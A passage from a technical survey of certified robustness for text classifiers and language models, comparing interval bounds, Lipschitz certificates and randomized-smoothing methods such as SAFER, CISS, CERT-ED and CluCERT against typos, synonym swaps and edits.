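IBP training raised robust accuracy against typos by 63 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5.6, while against synonyms it raised robust accuracy by only 7 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.1. With synonyms, adversarial training came within two points of IBP's robust accuracy and kept more clean accuracy.

Attacks also became less reliable as the set grew. The adversarially trained network had 74.9 percent accuracy under a typo attack, but its robust accuracy was only 25.8 percent. In one example that the attack missed, changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" flipped the prediction from negative to positive. So testing by attack is most misleading for the larger sets, where certification also lowers clean accuracy more.

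IBP could certify few texts for networks without special training. Huang and colleagues suspected that synonyms' vectors were too far apart, which makes the simplex large. They switched to word vectors that place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart, and the number of examples IBP could certify rose by up to 33.2 percent. Robust accuracy also improved, but clean accuracy fell slightly.

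Moving the synonyms closer together shrinks the set that enters the network but does not change how quickly the bounds loosen from layer to layer. Huang and colleagues tested only networks with a few layers, and they warn that IBP's bounds are likely to get looser with more.

### Insertions, deletions and arbitrary characters

Typos on neighbouring keys are a mild kind of edit. If any character can replace any other, the box at each position must contain every character's vector. Rocamora notes that the boxes then cover every text of the same length, even if the attacker may change only one character, and that verification becomes impossible. Insertions and deletions are a separate problem because they change the text's length, and IBP needs a fixed number of positions.

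A 200-character text has 200 possible single typos if each character can be replaced only by one neighbouring key. Allowing any insertion, deletion or replacement with an alphabet of 60 symbols raises the number of possible single edits to about 24,000, and gives roughly 290 million combinations of two edits.

Rocamora's convolutional networks, trained with a limited Lipschitz constant, can be certified against all three kinds of edit. As with other Lipschitz bounds, the certified radius is the margin divided by a limit on sensitivity, which here is the most that one edit can lower the margin. The method needs no list of variants, but it assumes that every edit lowers the margin as much as the worst possible edit. On AG News, certified accuracy was 38.80 percent for one edit and 13.93 percent for two.

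The IBP-trained network in the table had 87.1 percent robust accuracy on AG News against two typos. Much of this difference probably comes from which edits are allowed, although the networks and methods also differ. Results for "two character changes" therefore mean little without knowing which changes are allowed.

### Longer texts

A longer text gives an attacker more places to make changes, but it can also make each change matter less. Suppose a network averages n word vectors, and each word's box has radius r. If every word may change, the box around the average also has radius r, whatever the length. If only δ words may change, the radius is at most δr/n, so longer texts are easier to certify. If the network adds the vectors instead, the box around the sum has radius nr when every word may change.

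The longest texts in AG News have 722 possible typos, compared with 206 in SST, yet IBP training lowered clean accuracy on AG News by only 1.9 points, and typos caused almost no further errors. This may be partly because two typos are a small part of a news article, and many of the article's words usually point to its topic. However, the SST networks had to withstand three typos rather than two, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

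Attention also computes an average, but interval bounds lose much of this benefit because they don't require the weights to sum to 1. If every attention score can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the upper limits on the weights add up to 1.8 for two words, 5.6 for 20 and 6.9 for 100. The total never exceeds e² ≈ 7.4, so this loss levels off as texts get longer, but the next layer starts from the wider intervals.

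### Proving more than an unchanged answer

A certificate can also cover properties other than an unchanged predicted class. Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, studied networks that predict whether a premise implies a hypothesis. They required that deleting words from the premise never increase the network's confidence in its answer. Ordinary networks often violate this rule. For a fifth of the SNLI test pairs, a search could delete at least 78 percent of the premise without lowering the network's confidence.

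They tested this on the kind of attention network that Jia and colleagues used for SNLI. When a word is deleted, the other attention scores stay the same, and the remaining weights grow so that they sum to 1 again. The verifier computes the exact new weights for a single deletion at each position, takes the lowest and highest values, and extends these ranges to cover several deletions. It then applies IBP to the feed-forward layers.

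The rule leaves little room for loose bounds. In sentiment classification, a proof can succeed even if the bound overstates the damage by half the margin. Under this rule, though, deleting a word such as "the" may hardly change the network's confidence. The true value then lies just below the limit, and a slightly loose bound exceeds it, so the proof fails.

The next table also includes MNLI, a similar dataset whose premises are 6.2 words longer on average. The table's last column counts correct answers for which a beam search found no violation. The search deletes words step by step, keeping the ten most promising candidates. Like attack accuracy, the result is an upper limit on certified accuracy.

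| Data | Training | Clean | Certified | No violation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Ordinary | 77.2% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| SNLI | Adversarial, beam search | 76.1% | 5.5% | 23.8% |
| SNLI | IBP | 75.5% | 18.4% | 19.3% |
| MNLI | Ordinary | 60.0% | 7.8% | 8.8% |
| MNLI | Adversarial, beam search | 58.7% | 0.5% | 7.4% |
| MNLI | IBP | 45.0% | 17.4% | 19.1% |

For the IBP-trained network on SNLI, tighter bounds could add at most 0.9 points to certified accuracy, because all the other failures are wrong answers or real violations. IBP training lowered clean accuracy by less than two points on SNLI but by 15 on MNLI. MNLI's longer premises may partly explain the larger drop, but its texts differ in other ways, and even with ordinary training the network was 17 points less accurate on MNLI than on SNLI.

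For SNLI premises of up to 12 tokens, Welbl and colleagues could check every possible deletion. The IBP-trained network answered correctly and satisfied the rule on 20.7 percent of these examples, and IBP certified 19.3 percent. The adversarially trained network did so on 31.9 percent, but IBP certified only 5.1 percent. The network that was easier to certify was less robust on this check, whereas with typos IBP training had produced the most robust network. Welbl and colleagues tuned every network for high certified accuracy, which may explain part of the gap.

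Computing time was again no obstacle for IBP, which took three seconds for 300 examples. A brute-force search took almost 13 hours, even with a limit of 200,000 variants per example. Welbl and colleagues see two main obstacles to extending the method to BERT. BERT's depth would gradually loosen the bounds, and BERT splits some words into several tokens, so deleting one word can remove more than one token.

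### More classes and smaller margins

To certify a prediction among k classes, a method must prove that the predicted class keeps a positive margin over each of the other k − 1 classes. Whether the proof succeeds usually depends on the margin over the second most likely class. The margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities. A sentiment classifier that gives "positive" 95 percent and "negative" 5 percent has a margin of about 2.9, while a topic classifier that gives its two most likely topics 40 and 30 percent has a margin of about 0.29. If the allowed changes and the looseness of the bound together reduce each margin by 0.5, the proof succeeds for the sentiment classifier but fails for the topic classifier.

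With finer classes, the perturbation set can also include edits that change the correct label. Replacing "great" with "good" leaves a review positive, but it might lower a rating from five stars to four. In that case, a model certified to give both texts the same rating must be wrong on at least one of them, so a finer task may need a smaller set of synonyms.

The tests by Bouri and Saoud described earlier give a rough indication of how harder tasks affect certified training for text. IBP training reduced both networks' clean accuracy more on the ten topics of Yahoo Answers than on the two classes of IMDB, although the difference was small for the convolutional network.

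Image classification provides a longer series of results. The table shows the highest certified accuracy that Mao and colleagues report for each of three datasets at the stated radius. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and TinyImageNet contains small colour photographs. All three networks used SABR training.

| Dataset | Classes | Allowed change per pixel value | Clean | Certified | Certified share of correct answers |
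|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 25.5/255 | 99.0% | 98.3% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2/255 | 79.9% | 63.3% | 79% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 1/255 | 29.0% | 21.4% | 74% |

Certified accuracy falls by 77 points from the first dataset to the last, but clean accuracy falls by 70, so most of the decline comes from images that the network misclassifies even when they are unaltered. Certified training may still be responsible for part of the decline, because it also lowers clean accuracy. Mao and colleagues do not report the same networks' accuracy on TinyImageNet after ordinary training, so their results don't show how much of the decline comes from harder images and how much from certified training.

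The comparison also understates how much harder the later datasets are to certify, because the allowed change shrinks by a factor of 25. When Mao and colleagues raised the allowed change from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy fell to 35.0 percent. Larger networks helped only slightly. On TinyImageNet, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 20.5 to 21.4 percent.

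MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes, so the number of classes cannot explain the drop from one to the other. The datasets differ in image size, colour and variety. A controlled test would keep the images, the network and the radius fixed and change only the labels, for example by merging the 200 classes of TinyImageNet into ten. None of these experiments, on images or text, does this, so nobody yet knows how much task difficulty alone lowers certified accuracy.

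### Generated text

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, often about 50,000. Greedy decoding, the simplest method, picks the highest-scoring token and adds it to the model's input. To prove that rewording a prompt leaves a 100-token answer unchanged, a verifier must show that the chosen token outscores each of the other 49,999 at every step, which takes about 5 million comparisons in total. Some of the score margins will be very small, because a sentence can often continue equally well with "big" or "large".

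Suppose a verifier can certify 99 percent of tokens. If its successes were independent, it would certify a whole 100-token answer with a probability of

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37,

and a 500-token answer with a probability of less than 1 percent. Real failures are probably not independent. If they all fell in the same few answers, up to 99 percent of the 100-token answers could pass. If every answer contained exactly one failure, none would.

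A changed token also alters the input for all later ones. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, point out that a certificate for one token is valid only if all earlier tokens stay the same. This condition holds if each earlier token has its own certificate. The bounds then do not loosen from token to token, because each certified token has a single value rather than an interval. The verifier must still bound the whole network again at each step, because later tokens also depend on the altered prompt.

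The guarantee ends at the first token that the verifier cannot certify. The verifier could in principle continue with every token that might appear there, but two options at each of 20 positions give about a million continuations.

Ghitu and Wicker's certificates cover changes to the training data, not to the prompt, and rely on votes among separately trained models. With one altered training example, they could certify an average of about 6 to 8 tokens from the start of an answer. With nine, the average was between 0.25 and 1.3 tokens.

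It is also unclear what a certificate for generated text should guarantee. An answer that begins with "To" may be just as good as one that begins with "You", so requiring identical tokens is often too strict. In a chemical procedure, however, changing 2.3 grams to 2.2 may matter. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish stability (no token changes) from validity (the model never produces any output in a given harmful set). Validity allows harmless rewording, but someone has to define the harmful set in advance.

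Jia and colleagues left open whether IBP could give useful bounds for translation, and nobody appears to have published such a result since. The closest work is *Knowing When to Stop* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), which proved a much simpler property, that small changes to an image cannot make a model's output longer. The model takes a picture of one to three handwritten digits and lists the digits in order, using a four-layer image network and a small recurrent network that produces the output.

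They turned the whole process into an integer program, using interval arithmetic to limit the range of each value. At every step, the program has a yes-or-no variable for each vocabulary item, and exactly one must be "yes". With a vocabulary of ten digits and an end marker, a few steps need only a few dozen variables. A 100-token answer from a vocabulary of 50,000 would need 5 million. Even on the digit model, the proofs succeeded only for small pixel changes. For larger ones, the solver often reached its 30-minute limit without an answer.

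Wang and colleagues also studied a translation model, but they only attacked it. One altered input produced an output of 312 tokens where the original had six. Welbl and colleagues later wrote that the proofs covered translation, but *Knowing When to Stop* reports proofs only for the digit model.

More recent papers describe the same gap. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) states that existing network verifiers cannot handle the random choices and repeated steps of text generation. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) adds the very large number of possible inputs and outputs as an obstacle. BEAVER can bound the probability that a large model gives an unwanted answer, but only for one fixed prompt at a time, so its guarantee does not cover rewordings of that prompt.

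## Certificates from sampling, which do not depend on depth

Randomized smoothing takes a vote among a model's predictions on randomly altered copies of a text. Its certificate depends on how far an attacker's edits could shift the vote, so it avoids the looseness that builds up from layer to layer. It can therefore certify pretrained models such as BERT.

### From random swaps to a guarantee

SAFER, the method of Ye and colleagues, assigns each word a list of synonyms that an attacker may use and a pool of related words. To make one copy of a text, it independently replaces every word with a random member of that word's pool.

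Suppose an attacker swaps "best" for "finest", so each copy now draws its replacement from the pool for "finest". If each pool has 100 words and the two pools share 90, then 90 percent of the draws are as likely as before. The network gives the same answer to the same copy, whichever text it came from, so at most 10 percent of the votes can change. If the attacker swaps several words, a copy could have come from either text only if the replacement at every swapped position lies in both pools for that position, so the overlaps multiply.

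For each word, take the synonym whose pool overlaps least with the word's own pool, and let q be 1 minus the product of these overlaps. No allowed rewording can then change the share of votes for any class by more than q. In the worst case, the correct class loses q and a rival gains q, so the majority answer is safe if

share of the correct class − share of the closest rival > 2q.

The true shares would require classifying every possible copy, so Ye and colleagues estimate them from a sample. For n copies, k classes and a failure probability δ, they first subtract an allowance for bad luck from the lead:

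allowance = 2√(ln(k/δ) / 2n).

With 5,000 copies, two classes and δ = 1 percent, the allowance is 0.046.

Suppose an attacker can change three words in a film review, with overlaps of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. Their product is 0.727, so q is 0.273 and the lead must exceed 0.547. If the network classifies 4,600 of the 5,000 copies as positive and 400 as negative, the lead is 0.84, or 0.794 after the allowance, and the proof succeeds. If it classifies only 3,900 copies as positive, the lead is 0.514 after the allowance and the proof fails, even though 78 percent of the votes were correct.

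The attacker may still choose the worst allowed rewording, despite the randomness. The 1 percent is the chance that an unlucky sample certifies a text that should not be certified. Across the 1,250 IMDB reviews that Ye and colleagues tested, this allows at most 12 or 13 false certificates on average.

### Why depth drops out

A program can compute q from the word lists alone, before running any network, and the vote shares depend only on the network's answers. Two networks with the same vote shares therefore get the same certificate, even if one has two layers and the other a hundred. Extra layers do make each run slower.

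The bound can still be loose because it has to hold for every function that would produce the observed vote, including one whose output changes on exactly the copies that the two texts do not share. Ye and colleagues prove that such a function exists, so no method that uses only the vote shares can give a tighter bound. A real network may be much more robust than this worst case.

This kind of looseness grows with the number of words that can change. If 69 words each have an overlap of 0.99, the product falls below one half, and even a unanimous vote can't certify the prediction. SAFER can still certify long reviews because it builds its pools from chains of synonyms. If a word and everything linked to it form a group of at most 100 words, every member of the group has the whole group as its pool. The overlap is then exactly 1, so swaps within the group don't weaken the certificate. However,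 the vote can't distinguish between the members, much as if they all had the same vector. The pools differ from word to word only in larger groups, such as the one of 19,122 words described earlier.

### The first certificates for BERT

The maximum pool size controls how much noise the network has to tolerate. Ye and colleagues varied it for a convolutional network on IMDB.

| Maximum pool size | Clean | Certified | Difference |
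|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% | 22.9 points |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% | 11.2 points |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% | 6.9 points |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% | 4.9 points |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% | 2.4 points |

Larger pools of replacement words overlap more, which brings certified accuracy closer to clean accuracy. But they also include less similar words, so clean accuracy eventually drops. Certified training has a similar trade-off, but its constraint on the weights becomes more severe with depth.

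With pools of up to 100 words, BERT reached 87.35 percent certified accuracy on IMDB against any number of swaps. An ordinary BERT model had 91 percent accuracy on clean reviews and 20.1 percent under attack. Ye and colleagues trained only the top layer on randomly reworded reviews, without retraining BERT's own layers.

On the same synonym lists, interval bound propagation (IBP) certified 79.74 percent of reviews for a convolutional network, and SAFER certified 81.16 percent for a network of the same type. Sampling therefore gained little over interval bounds on a shallow network. Most of SAFER's advantage came from being able to use BERT, for which IBP gave no result.

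SAFER did much worse on a harder task, sorting Amazon reviews into five classes instead of two. With a convolutional network, it certified 24.92 percent of reviews, compared with 14.00 percent for IBP. Ye and colleagues don't give clean accuracy for this task, so it is unclear how many of the failures were reviews the model got wrong even without any word changes.

### Adding noise to vectors instead of words

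Zhao and colleagues retested SAFER with the synonym table of Jia and colleagues, which they describe as more complicated, and required 99.9 percent confidence. Certified accuracy on IMDB was 69.20 percent, barely above the 68.60 percent for IBP on a shallow network. They also found that SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96 to 82 percent as they increased the noise to make it more robust. They attribute this to the chains of synonyms, which connect many unrelated words. They were presenting a competing method, so they had less reason to tune SAFER carefully, but Ye and colleagues' own figures show the same kind of decline.

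The competing method, CISS, adds noise to a vector that represents the whole text. A shallow convolutional network, the encoder, produces this vector, and IBP gives the greatest distance D that the allowed swaps can move it. The program then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate, and BERT classifies the noisy copies after a small decoder has converted them into a suitable form. If the correct class has a vote share of at least p, with p above one half, the majority answer stays the same within

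certified radius = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A share of 90 percent gives a radius of 1.28σ, and 99 percent gives 2.33σ. The text is certified if the radius is at least D.

The number of samples limits this radius. Zhao and colleagues classify 30,000 noisy copies of each text to compute the certificate. Even if all the copies get the same label, this shows only that the true share is at least 99.977 percent, which gives a radius of 3.5σ. Using 3 million copies would raise the maximum radius to only about 4.6σ.

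More noise does not necessarily help either, because the encoder can offset it by spreading its vectors further apart. On Yelp, raising σ from 0.5 to 4 changed certified accuracy by only about 0.3 points. Training therefore has to reduce how far the swaps move the vector relative to the noise. CISS does this with a loss that penalizes the difference between D and the certified radius.

CISS certified 76.45 percent of reviews on IMDB and 90.58 percent on Yelp against every combination of swaps in the table. Accuracy under attack was 78.29 and 91.72 percent, so certified accuracy is within two points of robust accuracy. The interval bounds stop at the encoder, so BERT's twelve layers do not widen them. But everything BERT receives must first pass through a network small enough for IBP to handle, and then through the noise.

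### Insertions, deletions and rearranged words

SAFER and CISS cover only substitutions, so their certificates no longer apply if even one word is inserted. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses a different kind of noise for each type of edit. For substitution, it samples synonyms, drawing similar ones more often than distant ones. For reordering, it shuffles the words. It also shuffles them for deletion and insertion, adding random blanks for deletion and Gaussian noise on the word vectors for insertion.

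With BERT on IMDB and 100,000 samples per text, Zhang and colleagues report best certified accuracies of 89.6 percent for substitution, 92.4 for reordering, 90.8 for insertion and 91.4 for deletion, all close to ordinary BERT's clean accuracy of 91.5 percent. They do not attach a certified radius to these figures, which apparently count every correct text with a certificate, however small its radius. They show separately that certified accuracy falls as the radius grows.

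The radii for insertion are also hard to translate into actual word changes. One limits how far the word vectors move, and another limits how many places the words move in total. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a vector radius of 2 for BERT covers only about 11 percent of insertions drawn from a word's 50 nearest neighbours.

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) certifies a number of edits instead. Huang and colleagues point out that the limit on movement in Text-CRS can prevent it from certifying against even a single deletion. Suppose a text of 100 words fills the model's input and an attacker deletes the first word. The other 99 words each move one place, and the blank moves 99 places to the end, for a total of 198 places. The shuffling can certify a radius of at most 100, even with a unanimous vote, so the certificate doesn't cover this deletion. It may cover an edit near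 the end of the text, which moves fewer words.

CERT-ED deletes each word independently with a fixed probability p, often 90 percent, and lets the network vote on what remains. An attacker's edit can affect a copy only if the edited word survives. All traces of r edits disappear with probability p^r, so the vote shares can shift by at most 1 − p^r, and the majority answer is safe if

lead > 2(1 − p^r).

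This holds for any mix of r insertions, deletions and replacements, with any words. Suppose p is 0.9 and, after allowing for sampling error, the vote is 95% to 5%. The lead of 0.90 is enough to certify five edits, which require a lead of more than 0.82, but not six, which require more than 0.94. Even a unanimous vote can't certify more than six edits.

The table shows results for RoBERTa, a pretrained model similar to BERT. The last two datasets test whether a model can recognize spam and unreliable news. The median is the number of edits certified for a typical text.

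| Dataset | Average words | Clean, ordinary | Clean, 90% deleted | Median edits | Clean, 99% deleted | Median edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8% | 91.7% | 3 | 25.1% | 0 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 | 68.0% | 6 |
| Spam-assassin | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 | 84.2% | 25 |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.2% | 93.2% | 5 | 85.8% | 16 |

Long texts can tolerate far more deletion than short ones because many of their words indicate the same answer. At a deletion rate of 99 percent, the average AG News article has 0.4 words left, and accuracy falls to the level of guessing among four topics.

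Length is only part of the explanation. IMDB reviews and the spam messages have nearly the same average length, but at a deletion rate of 90 percent the median certified radius is two edits for reviews and six for spam. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment can depend on a single word, such as "not", whereas some other tasks depend on features spread throughout a text. Both experiments used the same network, noise and number of samples, so they are better evidence for the effect of the task than most comparisons from certified training.

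With 5,000 shortened copies per text, certification took 2.4 to 5.8 seconds on powerful GPUs. Linear bounds took longer for a single word in a six-layer model, although the hardware and the guarantees differ. The certificates hold with 95 percent confidence. They cover several edits, but a paraphrase would need far more, since rewriting one sentence can easily change ten words or more.

The published rankings of these methods are less reliable than the mathematics behind them. Zhang and colleagues tested BERT on IMDB and found that SAFER reached up to 86.4 percent certified accuracy and CISS up to 84.8 percent, whereas Zhao and colleagues found CISS ahead of SAFER. The teams used different synonym lists and settings, and each found its own method to be the best.

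### Votes by a large language model

Sampling requires only a model's answers, so it can work when the weights are secret. *CluCERT* applies it to ChatGPT-3.5 on sentiment (SST-2), news topics (AG News) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K), with 2,000 examples from each. A language model first ranks the input's words by importance and drops the less important ones. The program then makes 1,000 copies by hiding random words and filling the gaps with similar ones. It groups the copies by meaning, keeps only the largest group, and takes a vote.

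The average certified radius is 1.58 word swaps for sentiment, 3.51 for news and 1.16 for mathematics, at 95 percent confidence. Random masking alone gave average radii of 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. The paper reports clean accuracies of 91.0 percent for sentiment and 84.3 percent for news, but none for mathematics. Those accuracies come from separate attack tests that apparently used Vicuna, a smaller open model.

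These radii apply to the shortened text, so they are not worst-case guarantees for the original prompts. An edit to the full prompt could change which words the language model keeps. The proof also contains a factor γ, the greatest chance that the answer changes when at least one edited word remains visible in a copy. Setting γ to 1 would always be safe. *CluCERT* instead uses the vote share of the winning answer, which gives larger radii but assumes that two events are roughly independent. An attacker would look for edits that violate this assumption.

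The proof also assumes that once every edited word is hidden, the original and the edited text produce identical copies. This would be true if the filling depended only on the visible words, but the method fills each gap with a substitute for the hidden word, so an edit can still influence the copy. In addition, the method keeps only the largest group of copies, while the theorem limits shifts in the full vote and not in the filtered one. The results are therefore best read as estimates of how many swaps the system tolerates.

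### Guarantees without an attacker

Other certificates for language models use the same statistics but guarantee something different. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* puts a bound on the probability that a model will give a harmful answer to one fixed prompt, as judged by a classifier or a person. The uncertainty comes from the model's random choice of tokens.

The simplest approach is to generate n answers and count the harmful ones. If there are none, the probability of harm is at most

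1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

with confidence 1 − α. After 1,000 harmless answers, this limit is about 0.5 percent at 99 percent confidence. Showing that harm occurs less than once in a million answers would take about 5.3 million of them. The same formula applies to prompts drawn at random from a dataset, in which case it limits the failure rate over that dataset.

The paper's main method computes a lower limit on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer. It steers generation towards harmful answers and adds up the exact probabilities that the original model assigns to those it finds. If the search finds two such answers, with probabilities of one in a million and three in a million, the total risk is at least four in a million. The limit is certain as long as the judge of harm is right, and a poor search only lowers it. Because it is a lower limit, it can prove that a model is at least somewhat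 unsafe but not that it is safe.

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, certify against random typos, invisible characters and formatting changes. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on classification tasks in which the first generated token determines the answer. Let C be a limit on the average shift in a class score under such changes and V a limit on the variance of the shift. For a single prompt, the shift then stays below

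C + √(V/φ)

with probability at least 1 − φ. At φ = 1 percent, this is the average shift plus ten standard deviations. The formula needs no bound on individual layers. Zhou and colleagues also give a version that uses the Lipschitz constant, which would bring back the problem of bounding a deep network's sensitivity.

An average over random changes can hide a dangerous exception. If one of 10,000 rewordings flips the answer, a randomly chosen rewording is harmless 99.99 percent of the time, but an attacker needs only the one that flips it. The table compares the guarantees of the methods for language models. BEAVER is the verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues described earlier.

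| Method | What it guarantees | Inputs covered | Worst-case attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CluCERT* | The majority answer stays the same, if the approximations hold | All swaps of up to r words in the shortened text | Intended, but not proved |
| BEAVER | A bound on the probability of an unwanted answer | One fixed prompt | No |
| *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* | The probability of a harmful answer is at least a stated value | One fixed prompt | No |
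| Zhou and colleagues | The scores shift by less than a stated amount, with a chosen probability | Random typos and formatting changes | No |

### Where the difficulty moves

For classifiers, sampling largely solves the problem of depth. The 87.35 percent for BERT and the results for RoBERTa are worst-case certificates for pretrained transformers, and neither interval nor linear bounds have provided such certificates at useful accuracy. But the certificates cover only the vote over many copies of a text, so a company that runs BERT once per text, as is usual, gets no protection from them. Everyday predictions can use fewer copies than certificates do, but Huang and colleagues still used 100 in their attack tests, which means 100 runs per text instead of one.

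Zhou and colleagues point out that the vote can also be no more accurate than the network is on altered texts. Larger models may tolerate noise better, in which case scaling would help certification. None of these experiments varies model size alone to test this.

Harder tasks remain a problem because some lose the information they need when words are removed, and the bounds still weaken with every additional edit. Generated text is a more basic problem because a vote requires the model to give the same answer for many copies of the prompt. This works for a topic label or the final number in a math problem. For a long answer, small differences in wording would split the vote even if every answer meant the same thing. Grouping answers by meaning could restore a majority, but the guarantee would then depend on the program that groups them. None of these methods proves that a long generated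 answer keeps its meaning under every allowed rewording of the prompt.
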